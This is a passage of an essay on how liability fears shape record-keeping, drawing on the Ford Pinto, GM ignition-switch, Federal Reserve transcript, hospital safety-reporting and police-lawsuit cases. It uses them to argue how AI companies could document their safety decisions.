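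The false version of the Pinto story was still circulating nearly twenty years after Gary Schwartz's article corrected it. A journalist at the trade publication WardsAuto brought up exploding Pintos in a piece about Toyota, then published a correction after a Ford manager referred him to Schwartz's article.

None of this clears Ford. In the best-known Pinto lawsuit, the plaintiffs had evidence of failed crash tests and of a set of improvements that would have cost $15.30 a car. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages in 1981. The crash tests and cost estimates are much better evidence about Ford's decision than the famous memo, though they are less shocking to quote.

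An AI company could reasonably fear the same treatment. If it recorded that a five-week delay would cost $6 million, a headline might present that figure as the price the company had put on users' lives. The best protection is probably a complete file, with a sentence on each document saying who wrote it and why. A company that keeps only fragments will find it harder to correct a false impression.

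### Missing notes and forbidden words at General Motors

From the early 2000s GM fitted some small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. GM had received reports of stalling by 2005 but didn't begin a recall until February 2014. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

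GM's board hired a former federal prosecutor to find out why the company had taken so long to deal with the ignition problem, and his team interviewed 230 people. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes the problem passing through one committee after another, until it became almost impossible to identify who had decided anything. Some employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want them to. The investigators found no order against taking notes, so this belief alone was apparently enough to deter them.

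GM did give staff written advice about vocabulary. In May 2014 it signed a consent order with the car-safety regulator and paid $35 million for reporting the defect late. Material released with the order included a 2008 training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases for staff to avoid. Some, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", don't belong in an engineering report. But the list also included "safety", "defect" and "problem", and it is hard to warn colleagues about a dangerous part without using any of these words.

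The habit affected at least one important document. A draft bulletin about the ignition switch warned that cars could "stall", but the version that GM sent to dealers and the regulator in December 2005 left the word out, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014). Staff thought the word might attract the regulator's attention. A mechanic who searched the bulletins for "stall" might have missed the one that explained the problem.

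Cautious language can also mislead the people who use it. GM staff treated the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", not safety, because they did not connect the loose switch with airbags that failed to open, according to the ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?*. This misunderstanding probably did more harm than GM's list of words to avoid, but it might have ended sooner if someone had written "the driver has no airbag" in a memo in 2005.

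The most damaging gap in the record was the lack of a new part number for a redesigned switch. In 2006 the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version but kept the old number, so nothing on the part showed that it had changed. GM's own investigators couldn't understand why later cars had fewer failures. A Georgia family whose daughter had died in a Cobalt in 2010 sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer took switches apart and found the difference. The lawyer confronted the GM engineer with this evidence at a deposition in April 2013, and the recall followed ten months later. Discovery revealed a change that GM's investigators had missed, but the family settled in September 2013 and the public didn't learn about the defect until 2014.

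GM published Valukas's report although every page was marked privileged. People injured by the switches then asked for the investigators' interview notes, and a federal judge in New York ruled in 2015 that GM could withhold them. Outsiders got a candid account of the failure but could not check it against what the witnesses had said.

### What changed when the Federal Reserve published its debates

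GM's experience shows that fear of lawsuits can make people guarded, but not how much their decisions suffer. Some of the best evidence on that comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the 19 officials who set US interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help them write minutes, and most members believed that only the minutes were kept. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, disclosed that the staff had kept typed transcripts since the 1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish transcripts five years after each meeting. Greenspan had warned that publication would reduce debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

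The FOMC transcripts let researchers compare what the same people said before and after they knew that the public would read it. Ellen Meade coded the debates from 1989 to 1997 by hand and found disagreement in about 30% of the comments on short-term interest rates, but in only 7.5% of official votes (Meade's *The FOMC*, 2005). A company that recorded only its directors' votes would lose most of the evidence of their disagreement.

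Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used these data to test Greenspan's warning. They found that members became less likely to disagree aloud with his proposals after 1993, even allowing for economic conditions and forecasts. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, give the raw counts for voting members, who voiced disagreement 48 times out of 325 (15%) in the four years before 1993 and 27 times out of 320 (8%) in the four years after.

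The number of dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13, although the Federal Reserve had always published votes. This calls for caution, because publishing the transcripts gave members no obvious new reason to vote differently. Meade and Stasavage found no effect on votes after allowing for other influences. Swank and colleagues suspect that members had begun to settle their differences privately before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan visited governors individually before meetings, and that the governors later debated more freely among themselves the day before. But Meyer joined in 1996, so his recollections aren't evidence that these conversations were new.

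Publication also had benefits. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) used software to measure how the 19 people who were FOMC members in October 1993 spoke in the four years before and after the change. In interest-rate debates after the change, they cited 45% more numbers and spoke 30% more words, but asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer separate statements. They seem to have prepared more and argued less. Some of the fall in questions may be artificial, because staff lightly edited the later transcripts and may have removed short interruptions.

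The economy also changed over those years, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with those who had spent longer at the Federal Reserve. Publication should affect newer members more because they have more of a reputation to build, and it did. They brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance. In the less scripted debate on interest rates, they asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and were less likely to disagree with Greenspan. Even so, Greenspan and the others became more likely to take up topics that newer members had raised. The researchers conclude that better preparation mattered at least as much as the drop in disagreement, though they don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

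A newer study, *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026), analysed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Disagreement with the chair fell by about 10 percentage points among the governors in Washington and by about 4 among the presidents of the regional banks. But the researchers estimate that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, because they suppressed their personal biases to look competent and impartial. The estimated effect was positive in recessions and negative in booms. These estimates depend on a mathematical model of what each member knew and wanted, so they are less secure than the counts of who disagreed.

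### How far a central bank resembles a company

The Federal Reserve's committee and an AI company's leadership are both small groups of experts who make repeated decisions under uncertainty and care about their reputations. The differences between them mostly suggest that a company's staff would be more guarded. A jury may read a safety researcher's email, whereas nobody can win damages from a central banker by quoting a transcript. Governors have terms of up to fourteen years, while a company can usually dismiss a researcher at short notice. The Federal Reserve also tries to follow the spirit of a law on open government, which makes it harder for the committee to hold its whole debate outside recorded meetings, while a company's executives can talk over dinner.

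The Federal Reserve also published every word, which an AI company doesn't need to do to explain why it changed a safety threshold. The Bank of England offers a better model. Its interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of each meeting and reads prepared statements on the second. As Hansen and colleagues describe, the bank decided in 2015 to publish transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay. This should keep most of the benefit of careful preparation without discouraging people from thinking aloud. An AI company could likewise leave a debate about a threshold unrecorded, as long as anyone who still disagreed at the end wrote down why.

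### The candour objection

Each step in the objection to opening companies' safety files needs checking: that staff will write less, that executives will decide with worse information, and that the public will end up with a less complete record and a more dangerous product.

The objection to a duty to record reasons assumes that people write less frankly when they expect outsiders to read their words. Evidence from GM and the Federal Reserve supports this, and courts often let federal agencies leave internal advice and drafts out of the administrative record so that officials can speak freely. But staff at AI companies already know that lawyers may read their messages, so a new duty would make them only somewhat more guarded. GM's staff became guarded without any such duty.

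The argument also assumes that frank discussion can move off paper with little harm to the company. That is true of a few sensitive sentences, but engineers need written records to do their jobs. Someone testing a model has to know which version she is testing, what counts as a failure and what the last test found, and she can't get all that from phone calls, especially when colleagues leave. GM avoided creating an awkward document in 2006 by not recording the new switch, but its own investigators then spent years on a puzzle that one line would have solved. Comments beside the test results, such as "I wouldn't ship this", are likely to disappear, which is a real loss because a score alone doesn't show that anyone was worried.

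A third assumption, that a company is safer in court with a thin record, is only partly true. Boeing's directors faced a lawsuit over the lack of safety discussions in their minutes, and a jury was told it could hold Google's disappearing chats against the company. But judges rarely punish a company for a document that nobody wrote, so avoiding written records can still protect it. A law requiring companies to give a written reason each time they loosen a safety rule would change that, because failing to write one would itself be a violation.

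Finally, a company doesn't have to choose between frankness and disclosure, as the objection assumes, because it can send different kinds of writing to different readers. Staff could describe their doubts to an outside safety body in confidence, while a court could still obtain the decision, the evidence and the name of the person responsible. This would appeal to people who complain quietly and don't want their names in an answer to a subpoena like Alabama's.

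### Confidential safety reports in hospitals

A 1999 Institute of Medicine report estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed at least 44,000 Americans a year. Doctors and nurses were reluctant to report errors because a patient's lawyer might obtain the reports. Congress responded with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which lets hospitals send reports to outside specialists called patient safety organisations. These reports, and the analysis of them, are privileged, so patients who sue generally can't get them. The act also protects employees from retaliation if they report in good faith.

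Suppose an infusion pump twice gives the wrong dose without hurting anyone. A nurse reports both errors through the protected system, but the hospital keeps using the pump, and a third error injures a patient. He can get his own medical records, which the act doesn't protect, and his lawyer can question the nurse under oath. But he probably can't get her reports, which would be the best evidence that the hospital had known about the danger, and he may not even learn that she wrote them.

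Florida's voters had chosen the opposite policy in 2004, when they gave patients a constitutional right to see records of medical errors. When the family of a woman who had suffered severe brain damage sued a Jacksonville hospital, the hospital handed over some records and withheld others as privileged under the federal act. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that a hospital can't use the federal privilege to shield records that state law requires it to keep. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about how far the privilege extends.

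It is hard to say whether the protection has made patients safer. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that about 59% of the hospitals it studied worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those considered it valuable. This is encouraging evidence that hospitals use the system, but their opinions of it don't show that fewer patients were harmed.

A similar privilege for AI companies would need firm limits. If it covered every document about safety, it would shield the researcher's memo to the head of product, along with the parents' best evidence. Congress left medical records outside the hospital privilege. An AI company's privilege would similarly exclude the test results, the old and new thresholds, the decision, and any objection that reached the person who made it. The privilege could then cover what the researcher told outside specialists about a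 near miss. She would be freer to speculate in that report, and the company could not hide a decision by sending the specialists a copy.

### What police departments learn from being sued

Even a full and frank record improves later decisions only if somebody at the company reads it. In *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence*, the UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz used documents and interviews to study whether police departments learn from lawsuits against their officers. She found that officials rarely have much useful information about the suits, and that some departments systematically ignore the information they have. Courts nonetheless tend to assume that the cost of these suits makes officials improve their practices.

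A civil rights lawyer in New York interviewed officers for a case about the city's jails and found that they didn't know how often people had sued them. The city's lawyers usually keep that information to themselves, as she explains in WNYC's *Police are 'shielded' from repercussions of their abuse*. Similarly, GM's in-house lawyers settled ignition cases for years, sometimes after outside lawyers had warned of punitive damages, but the general counsel didn't hear about the defect until February 2014.

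A few police departments do better. Schwartz (2012), in *What Police Learn from Lawsuits*, acknowledges that litigation produces biased information about a small number of incidents, often years late. The departments she studied made up for this by collecting information at every stage of a case instead of waiting for the verdict, comparing it with their other data, and having independent auditors look for patterns. Schwartz (2015) describes police departments and hospitals that study the complaints, depositions and expert reports from their own lawsuits to learn about their own conduct.

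These findings weaken the hope that executives will act more carefully because they expect to see their emails in court. The people who rewrite a chatbot's self-harm rules may never read the depositions about the last version. An AI company could have them read those depositions, and could ask an auditor to compare each lawsuit with the company's incident reports and test results. Its lawyers might well object, because notes from these reviews could become evidence in the next case.
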